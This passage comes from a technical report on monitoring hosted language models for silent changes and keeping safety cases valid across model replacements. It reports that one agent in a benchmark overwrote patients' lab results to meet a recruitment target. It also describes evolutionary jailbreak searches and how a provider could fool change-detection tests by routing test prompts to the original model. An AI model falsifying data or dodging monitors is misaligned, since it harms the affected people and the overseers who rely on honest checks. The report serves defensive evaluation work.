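5. Raise an alarm when the results fall outside the recorded range, and repeat the run before acting on it.

Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each kind of risk, so that an improvement in one area cannot hide a failure in another. In their example of a coding assistant, over 95% of the database code must pass its tests, and every structured output must have a valid format.

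They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. One database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, which is possible, but there were too few runs to rule out chance.

Running large benchmarks often enough to detect model changes is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which ran standard tests on five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss real changes. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with a copy that had lower-precision weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original scored 78.2% and the copy 77.8%.

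### Comparing two sets of answers

Canary prompts catch only the kinds of change that the deployer thought to test for. *Model equality testing*, a method that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2024, checks for any difference between two sets of answers. The insurer would collect several answers to each of 25 prompts this month, do the same next month, and then calculate how much the two sets differ.

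The measure of distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If P is the distribution of the old answers and Q that of the new ones, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two old answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two new ones, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are, which Gao and colleagues do by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the model is unchanged, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms cancel.

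Suppose the assistant answers a prompt with "yes" or "no", and its share of "yes" answers has fallen from 90% to 70%. Two old answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new answers with probability 0.58, and an old and a new answer with probability 0.66. The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

With a limited number of answers, the discrepancy is rarely zero, even if nothing has changed. A *permutation test* shows how large it could be by chance. The insurer pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the insurer concludes that the model's outputs have changed.

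The test needs only text, but it is poor at detecting changes that affect a minority of requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from a lower-precision copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm no more often than by chance. Anthropic's routing bug affected at most 16% of requests, so the test could easily have missed it. A fault that damages answers more severely than reduced precision does would be easier to detect.

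Harmless formatting differences can also set off an alarm. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equality test flagged one hosting service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

A *single-token fingerprint* is a cheaper version of the same idea. The deployer repeatedly asks a question to which the model gives varying one-word answers, such as a random choice between two colours, and counts how often it gives each word. Clearly different proportions in a later count suggest that something has changed. Each answer is very short, but the deployer needs many of them. It needs about 390 answers before a change and 390 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that one word's share has moved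 from 50% to 60%.

Asking a model what it is called does not reliably reveal a change. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually gave their family name and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. A hidden system prompt could also make a model give a false name.

### Comparing a hosting service with a local copy

If the model's weights are public, the deployer can run a local copy and compare its answers with those from a hosting service. The *rank-based uniformity test* of Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, because the local copy generates the other answers needed for the comparison. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and generated 100 local answers to each.

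The tester scores each answer by how predictable it is. The local model ranks all possible tokens at each position, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The tester then calculates the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, this share, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

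After n prompts, the tester sorts the shares from smallest to largest and checks how evenly they are spread, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The fraction inside the brackets is where the i-th smallest share would lie if the shares were evenly spaced. A large ω² means that the service's answers are unusually predictable, unusually surprising or otherwise unlike the local ones.

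Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a substitute model from 0% to 100%, and averaged the test's detection rate across those shares. A score of 1 would mean that the test always detected the substitute. The most important of these results for safety is that the test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers. It scored 0.39 to 0.64 for models stored at 4-bit precision, but essentially failed at 8-bit precision, scoring only 0.05 for both Gemma and Mistral.

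Among commercial services hosting Llama 3.2 3B, the test flagged Nebius's version in 96% of trials and Novita's in 99%. The cause may simply be different serving software, but a deployer should not assume that safety results from a local copy apply to these services. The insurer cannot use this method on a proprietary model, because it has no authentic copy of the weights.

### Tracking log probabilities

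Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms (*log probabilities*). The text shows only which tokens were sampled, while log probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes with one-letter prompts and one-token answers.

The deployer sends "x" several times in each of two periods. It averages each token's log probability within each period, then calculates S, the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. If a token is missing from one response, the deployer assigns it the lowest log probability in that response. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

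To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five published models. Log-probability tracking separated originals from altered versions with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for model equality testing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

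They then monitored 189 model endpoints (a model as served by one company) from 10 providers every hour for over four months. A 5% false-alarm rate would be too high to be useful here, because a deployer testing one unchanged model every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year. So they compared each 24-hour period with the one before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule might miss a change that a provider introduced very gradually, since neighbouring days would look alike.

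This identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes, but none confirmed any. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, although about six would be expected at the average rate. Microsoft's Azure service showed two changes across four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o. How well pinning protects a deployer therefore seems to depend heavily on who serves the model.

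Log-probability tracking is the best of these methods, but it is often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025. Without log probabilities or a temperature setting, the insurer would have to rely on repeated text samples for its newer Claude models.

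### Costs and false alarms

Chauvin and colleagues calculated the annual costs below for running through the prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. To compare sensitivity, they also deleted part of a model's weights, and the table gives the smallest deletion each method reliably detected. The figures for fingerprints follow from the example above.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
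|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary prompts (100 algebra questions) | Text | $332 a year | 1/16 of weights deleted | Depend on the threshold |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 a year | Half of weights deleted | 8–14% after a change of chip alone |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per test | 4-bit precision in some models | 6–9% after a change of chip alone |
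| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year | 1/1,024 of weights deleted | Unknown for real services |
| Single-token fingerprint | Text | About 780 short answers per comparison | One word's share moving from 50% to 60% | 5% by design |

A determined provider could defeat most of these methods by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in *trusted execution environments*, secure areas of a chip that can prove which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced total output by less than 3%. But the provider has to offer one, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

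### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from any of these tests means the outputs have probably changed, but it doesn't identify the cause or show whether the system has become less safe. One of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found was probably a superficial change in how the software spelled tokens, because the probabilities had stayed the same. A new chip could shift many probabilities slightly without making any answer more harmful.

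The size of the statistical change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A sensitive monitor would probably have detected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but only a test for sycophancy could have identified the problem.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety. A provider could weaken its filter for dangerous requests without affecting the log probabilities, because the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger that filter. The insurer needs both a sensitive general monitor and canary prompts that test the filters and its own fraud rules.

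When an alarm persists, the insurer should save the new answers, check the provider's incident notices and rerun the most safety-critical of its 1,000 prompts. It may also have to re-examine other evidence, depending on which claims in its safety case relied on the model's old behaviour.

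## Tracing a model change through a safety case

Once the insurer knows that its model has changed or soon will, it must find out which parts of its safety case still hold. Engineers who build trains, aircraft and nuclear reactors face the same task whenever they modify a system. Their safety standards require them to keep the safety case up to date but don't explain how, according to *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's review of research from 2000 to 2020. Most methods that researchers have proposed start from a diagram of the safety case's argument.

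### Goal structuring notation

The usual safety case diagram uses *goal structuring notation* (GSN), defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A *goal* is a claim about the system. A *strategy* explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A *solution* refers to evidence. *Context* states the conditions under which a claim applies, such as the system's version or its users. The overall claim is at the top of the diagram and the evidence is at the bottom.

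A simplified version of the insurer's diagram would contain these elements:

- Claim: the assistant is acceptably safe for handling customers' claims. Context: the model snapshot, system prompt, filters and settings. Strategy: deal with each hazard separately.
  - Claim: it will not cause large financial losses.
    - Claim: the server rejects any single payment above €2,000. Evidence: a test of the server.
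    - Claim: the assistant rarely orders a wrong payment below €2,000. Evidence: scores on the fraud prompts.
  - Claim: it does not reveal one customer's medical details to another. Evidence: scores on the privacy prompts.
  - Claim: staff will notice harmful behaviour quickly. Evidence: a trial of the monitor.

Even this context may be incomplete, because *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also counts document retrieval, caching and routing as parts of the configuration that an assessment covers. When the model is hosted, the insurer cannot see all of these and can record only what the provider discloses.

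### From challenge to repair

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) sets out the standard method for updating such a diagram. Kelly and McDermid developed it after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Three of its five steps assess the damage to the safety case, and the other two repair it.

The process begins when somebody recognises a challenge to the safety case, which can be difficult. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers when they pass a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, making the assumption false even though nobody has altered the train. The insurer can learn of a new model from a retirement notice or a canary prompt, but neither will alert it if its staff stop reading the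 payments they approve.

In step two, an engineer expresses the challenge in the notation by crossing out the element it contradicts. The element will be a piece of evidence, a context item or a top-level requirement, because these connect the argument to the outside world. For example, a bug in the test software contradicts a piece of evidence, and a new snapshot contradicts the context item that names the old one.

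The engineer then traces the impact along the links in the diagram. Damaged evidence casts doubt on the claim it supports and on every claim above it. Damage to context spreads much further, because every claim inherits the context of the claims above it. The insurer's claim about medical details doesn't mention a model, but it describes the assistant running on one particular snapshot. If the snapshot changes, every claim under that context item describes a different system. The model is context for the insurer's top claim, so this step flags the whole diagram, including the payment limit.

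Kelly and McDermid intend this step to be pessimistic. It identifies everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. They suggest recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision in the diagram, because a wrong decision can lead engineers to miss damage further along the argument.

Step four is to choose a recovery. The insurer can weaken the requirement by tolerating more wrong payments, restrict the context by confining the assistant to simple claims, or find new evidence by testing the new model. Any of these may damage another part of the argument. If the insurer lowered the payment limit to €500, for example, customers with larger claims might wait longer, contrary to a promise of prompt payment. The engineer therefore has to trace the recovery through the diagram in the same way as the original change.

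Last, the engineer repairs the argument from the top down, starting with the most general damaged claim, checking whether it can stay as worded, and then working down to the evidence. This order makes the insurer less likely to spend two weeks renewing evidence for a claim it is about to drop.

GSN doesn't show how one piece of evidence depends on another, so the method can miss some effects of a change. This matters for language models. The insurer's scores, for example, depend on the judge that assigned them, but the insurer's diagram doesn't include the judge. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge the problem and advise engineers to work out such dependencies before they start tracing.

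### Margins and diverse evidence

A safety case's main claim can still hold when some of the evidence supporting it is undermined. Kelly and McDermid work through an example in which a computer must respond within five seconds to shut down a nuclear reactor. Analysis of the program code gave a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that analysed the code.

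The 2.7-second result is now in doubt, but the tests still support the five-second claim. The two independent lines of support are *diverse evidence*, since each would be enough on its own. The tests also leave a *safety margin* of 2.6 seconds, so the claim would survive a moderate error in them. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to the crumple zone of a car. The engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, but the best repair is probably to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, they would have to reword one claim, but the claim above it would still hold.

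These defences give less protection against a change of model. The reactor's tests and code analysis concerned the same computer, which had not changed. If the insurer replaces its model, a comfortable margin on the old model's score is little evidence about the new one. A prompt evaluation, a red-team exercise and six months of incident records also help little if all three describe the old model, because one change undermines them all. Kelly and McDermid call this a common-mode failure. To stay supported after a model change, a claim needs at least one source of support that doesn't depend on the model, which is why the payment limit is so valuable.

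### The cost of flagging too much

The main criticism of these methods is that they flag far more of a safety case than a change has affected. Cârlan and colleagues found 65 papers describing 26 approaches to safety case maintenance. By their classification, 17 of the 26 can flag elements that are still valid. The more accurate approaches handle only particular systems or types of change, such as a new failure rate for a hardware component.

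The approaches also leave much of the work to people. Fifteen identify the elements that a change affects directly but don't trace the consequences through the rest of the argument. Only two estimate the size of the effect. The most worrying gap for the insurer is that Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that deals with a changed assumption about the system's context, so an engineer has to check by hand every argument that depends on that assumption.

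*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) gives some evidence of how long such work takes. It draws on interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems, with over a million lines of code. The engineers each spent an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis. They did about one analysis a week, or one to two hours per analysis, but individual estimates of an average analysis ranged from five minutes to two days.

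The engineers most often complained that they struggled to see the point of the analyses or to persuade colleagues of it. Senior engineers also struggled with the number of documents. Tracing a change through the code seemed easier than working out which requirements and tests it affected. One engineer said he had no way to check his own answers.

These figures are estimates from one company, and they don't show how much time went on false alarms. They do suggest that people will resist a method that flags everything. If the insurer's staff receive a list of 200 possibly affected items for every new snapshot, they may start ticking them off unread, much like the train drivers with their buzzer. But missing a real effect can be worse. Borg and colleagues note that inadequate impact analysis has contributed to accidents, so a more precise method is useful only if it doesn't miss real effects.

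### Finer dependency records

One remedy is to record in more detail what each piece of evidence depends on. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes attaching to each piece of evidence an *input manifest* that lists everything used to produce it, with version numbers. A program can then find the manifests that list outdated versions.

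The program can also follow the manifests of the inputs, which would fill the gap that Kelly and McDermid left. The insurer's manifest for its test scores would list the judge, and the judge's manifest would list the human gradings used to check it. If someone found errors in those gradings, the search would reach the test scores too. Jaradat and colleagues had not built the tool when they described it.

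*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm meant to reduce false alarms without missing real damage. It marks each element of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. In the paper's example, engineers remove a backup switch that prevents a car's sliding door from opening at speed, and the algorithm marks eight elements for revision and four for rechecking. Kokaly and colleagues assume that a revision takes two units of effort and a recheck takes one. They also add effort for each technical term that needs revising, which brings the total to 48 units.

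Linking individual terms, rather than whole claims, to the car's components greatly reduces the total, to 28. The algorithm still flags the same 12 elements, but engineers have less to rewrite in each.

Other refinements do reduce the number of flagged elements. If either of two claims is enough to support a third, doubt about one does not necessarily mean the third must be reviewed, although Kokaly and colleagues concede that confidence in the third may fall. An expert can also list the kinds of change that cannot affect a given claim. This is feasible for a door that is either open or closed, but much harder for a language model, because nobody can list in advance which behaviours a change in the weights will not affect.

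*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when a model changes materially, developers can often reuse an AI evaluation's task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs.

### Conditions that a program can check

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) express evidence as formulas and measurements rather than the usual documents that somebody has to read. They built a prototype for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The vehicle's safety case treats false detections as a nuisance rather than a danger, provided that whatever is following the vehicle stays far enough back to stop.

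Cheng and colleagues write this condition as a formula using the distance between the vehicles and their braking distances. They also label it with searchable terms such as "braking distance". When the vehicle moves to a factory with faster traffic, a program can find the formula, insert the new values and check whether the condition still holds.

*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into rules that a computer can apply to any safety case. If an assumption becomes invalid, the software marks every claim made in its context as invalid. It doesn't mark claims as valid when an assumption is correct, because a correct assumption is not enough to prove a claim. Engineers can also search for claims that depend on a context mentioning a GPT model, or for evidence more than 180 days old. The insurer could run the first search on the day a retirement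 notice arrived.

A program can easily check that the payment limit is still €2,000 or that the model name is the one the insurer tested. But no formula predicts how often a new model will approve a fraudulent claim, the way one predicts braking distance, so somebody has to run the test before a program can compare the model's score with the required minimum.

### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* incorporates new evidence while the system is in use. Researchers first developed the idea for software that reconfigures itself. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) argues that each time such software adapts, it needs new evidence that it will still operate safely. Cârlan and colleagues found that these early systems could handle changes to certain settings but not new hazards or requirements.

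Cârlan later worked with other colleagues on dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a semi-automated system that links claims to *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken while the model is in use. For the insurer, one indicator might be the share of payments that staff later reverse. If it rose above an agreed level, the system would reopen the safety case's claim about small payments.

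Such a link can catch gradual deterioration that nobody would treat as a change. But it works only for harms that somebody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. Indicators also come too late to protect the first customers of a new model.

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, offer a *continuous-evolution pattern* for systems that change repeatedly. The pattern is a reusable outline for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version performs no worse than the old one on safety tests, that the indicators stay within preset limits, and that an audit trail records who approved the update.

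The second of these needs care because the pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", and a small test can easily meet that condition by failing to detect a real decline. With 20 answers from each model, the insurer would usually find no significant difference even if the refusal rate for a fraudulent request had fallen from 98% to 90%. A better approach is to set the largest acceptable decline beforehand and show with high confidence that the real one is smaller. Lee and colleagues use this stricter test in another of their patterns.

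Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. Five successive updates could each lose one percentage point and pass, leaving the assistant five points worse than the version the insurer originally approved. Keeping the first approved score as a fixed baseline would reveal this. Lee and colleagues' case study of an AI system that evaluates government tenders uses a different pattern, so it doesn't show how well the continuous-evolution pattern works.

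*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each claim in advance with the effort needed to renew its evidence, then ranking the claims that a change reopens by that effort and by their importance to safety. The ranking would help a deployer with 60 days' notice and 113 days of work decide where to start.

### The R-BED evidence register

Monitoring can show that something has changed without showing how to respond. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) therefore argues that evidence needs explicit expiry conditions. These should specify which changes invalidate a claim, which signals count as a warning, and how much testing must follow.

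*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), published in November, describes the most detailed scheme of this kind, an evidence register. Each entry in the register covers one piece of evidence for a claim. It records the *configuration pins*, the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls at the time of the test. It also has a review date and, optionally, an expiry date after which the evidence no longer counts. Permission to operate the system can last only as long as the evidence it depends on remains valid.

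Each entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and whether each is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. A table then gives the default outcome.

| Size of the change | Peripheral component | Relevant component | Critical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
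| Minor change | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Major change | Review | Retest | Invalid |

If evidence is marked "no effect", the owner only records the change. If it is marked "review", a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a deadline, but it cannot support a new decision until someone repeats the test. Invalid evidence no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved. If an entry declares no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so an incomplete record creates more work.

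This table is hard to apply to silent updates, because the insurer can't classify a change it knows almost nothing about. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a similar scheme that includes "unknown" as a possible outcome and allows reuse of evidence only when the record is complete and the dependencies are unchanged. That seems the safer default for hosted models.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested R-BED in practice, and lists as an open question whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. The published R-BED software doesn't include the register, which exists only as a demonstration script with invented data. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a related proposal for the reusable skills of AI agents, raises a question that also applies to R-BED: whether recording evidence this way leads to better decisions than ordinary version rules and permission checks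 at the same cost.

The register also doesn't account for small changes adding up. If the test scores list the system prompt as relevant, a two-line edit counts as a patch, which the table marks "no effect". The insurer could make 50 such edits and end up with an entirely different prompt, and the table would still give the same result each time. Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated changes. A simple way would be to compare the current prompt with the one the insurer tested, rather than with last week's.

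*Recursive Governance* (2026) takes the opposite approach, treating every new model version as a complete break. The operator suspends the AI agent at once, discards the record of normal behaviour that its monitor uses, and restores the agent only after full revalidation. It allows no exceptions for higher-risk agents. This avoids arguments about which changes are "minor" and is a reasonable response to an unannounced change in a dangerous system. For a planned replacement, the insurer can avoid the suspension by testing the successor while the old model is still running.

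### Replacing the insurer's snapshot

Suppose the insurer replaces its snapshot with a newer one. It should classify this as a major change, since it doesn't yet know how differently the new model behaves, and the replacement also requires a new fine-tune. R-BED's default table, with some plausible dependencies, gives the following results for the insurer's evidence.

| Evidence | Dependence on the assistant's model | Outcome |
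|---|---|---|
| Scores on the 1,000 prompts | Critical | Invalid |
| Judge's agreement with human graders | Relevant: people checked it on the old model's answers | Retest |
| Trial of the text monitor | Relevant: its threshold suits the old model's phrasing | Retest |
| Experts' review of whether the prompts cover known frauds | Peripheral: a new model may be open to new tricks | Review |
| Test of the payment limit | None | No effect |

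Whether evidence is marked "retest" or "invalid" makes little difference here, because approving the new model is a new decision and the insurer must repeat the tests before relying on either kind of evidence. The grace period for a retest would help only if the model had already changed without warning.

The payment limit still applies after the model changes because the server enforces it on every request, whichever model made it. Whether the evidence for the limit is still valid depends on how the insurer obtained it. If testers asked the assistant to pay €5,000 and no money left the account, the old model may have refused to try, so the test would not show that the server enforces the limit. If they sent the request straight to the server and the server rejected it, the evidence is still valid because the test did not involve the model.

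Srivastava reaches a different result in a very similar example. An invented customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a server blocks those above a limit. In the final test, all 60 forced attempts to exceed the limit fail. The register still lists the model as critical to this evidence, so a major model change invalidates the evidence. Srivastava describes these entries as illustrative assumptions, and this one seems too strict for the narrow claim that the server rejects large refunds. It makes more sense for a broader claim about losses, because a new model might use the payment tool differently, for example by splitting one €5,000 payment into three smaller ones.

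For that reason, the insurer's claim about large financial losses no longer holds, although the limit still applies. A model that ordered 100 wrong payments of €1,900 would cost the insurer €190,000 without exceeding the limit.

The insurer could repair this part of the argument before it tests the new model. Suppose it can tolerate a loss of €50,000 a day. If the server also capped the assistant's total payments at €20,000 a day, the claim would hold for any model, with a margin of €30,000. The insurer would have to confirm that the assistant has no other way to make payments, and that the cap doesn't delay valid claims after a storm.

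A similar control could protect medical details. In Srivastava's example, the server gives the agent only the logged-in customer's records, so the model never receives other customers' records and cannot reveal them. Even with both controls in place, the insurer would still need to run the new model to get new evidence on how often it wrongly approves or rejects small claims, and on whether the monitor detects these errors.

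## Re-running safety evaluations on the replacement model

The insurer has chosen a successor model and is about to rerun its 1,000 prompts. With the retirement date approaching, someone will probably suggest skipping most of them, on the assumption that a newer model from the same provider is at least as safe as the old one. Several research teams have checked this assumption by running the same tests on older and newer models from the same product families.

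### Whether newer models are safer

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how models behave when they cannot meet a target honestly. Its test set, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 dismissed the other 25 patients' lab results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

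Each scenario has one version that requires the model to meet the target and another that only stresses the target's importance. Four language models scored every run from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a median score of 3 or more as misbehaviour. They compared nine older models with their successors.

| Product family | Versions | Older model | Newer model | Change in points (95% interval) |
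|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
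| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

The successor model misbehaved less often than its predecessor in five families and more often in four. With only 40 scenarios, most of these changes could be due to chance, except the increases in Grok and GPT. Average severity clearly fell in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, although their rates of misbehaviour did not clearly change.

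A deployer can't estimate its own risk from this table. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when applying to renew a research grant, even though the two scenarios involved nearly the same task. Li and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare versions, not to estimate how often a deployed agent will misbehave.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, also found changes in both directions. They tested four models, and later the models' successors, with 726 prompts that 26 professional red teamers had written to provoke harmful behaviour. Half of the prompts included an image. People rated how harmful the answers were. The share of successful attacks rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral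 and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen.

The GPT total combines two opposite changes. Text attacks succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5 (26%, down from 30%), but attacks with images succeeded three times as often (27%, up from 9%). An insurer whose customers upload photographs of damaged cars would need to know the image figure. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which may explain part of the rise.

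These numbers are less reliable than the total of 82,256 ratings suggests. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so a change in the raters may account for some of the difference. The paper also gives two inconsistent sets of results for the older models. The figures above come from its appendix and match the changes it reports. The newer GPT and Claude models did worse than the older ones on both sets.

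A fixed set of attacks cannot show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) therefore used an evolutionary search to develop new attacks for each of four generations of Google's Gemma. The search started from 400 harmful requests, varied how they were disguised (for example, with role play or a simple code), and kept the best attack of each type. A small language model judged whether Gemma's answers were harmful.

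| Model | Attacks developed for this model | Original requests, undisguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, the model it replaced, and Gemma 4 was the hardest to attack. Mitra suspects that adding image understanding to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also handles images. He ran the search three times per model, too few for a statistically significant result, although every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or 4. A larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

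The most favourable evidence for newer models concerns the security of the code they write. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families each write 100 programs for each of 119 programming tasks. They ran every program once to see whether it worked and once with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. In every family, more programs from the newest models passed both tests than from the oldest.

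Some weaknesses still came back in newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that the models handled worst. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote more code that an attacker could overload. Earlier models had solved the task with a plain text search, while the newer ones used a more powerful kind of search pattern, which an attacker can make extremely slow to run.

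By contrast, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 21 models with public weights, found that the rates at which models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones were fairly stable within a family. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, for example, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. With so few generations to compare, the tests of whether models differ more between families than within them were not statistically significant. Al Hasan and Biswas consider one version reasonably representative of its family for the generations they tested, but say their data cannot show whether this will hold for future generations.

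The conflict is smaller than it looks because the studies tested different things. The Llama and Qwen comparison used hateful statements not adapted to the model under test, and the Llama models already complied so rarely that their compliance rate could hardly fall. The other studies put models under pressure, attacked them or examined technical side effects of their work. A provider may keep a similar refusal policy from one generation to the next while the models' resistance to attacks or behavior when using tools changes a great deal. The insurer could reasonably use a model family's record to decide which successor to test first, but not as evidence in its safety case.

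### What a total score hides

An unchanged total score can conceal negative flips. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, counted them in fine-tuned versions of small public models. If the test has N items, then

negative flip rate = (number of items the old model passed and the new model fails) / N

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of the items were negative flips, meaning that Llama 1 answered them correctly and Llama 2 did not. About 10.44% must have flipped the other way to produce the new score. Flips were most common when the two models had similar scores, which is when a deployer looking at the totals would see no reason to worry.

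More recent models behave similarly. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions about specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a single wrong answer may be bad luck. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

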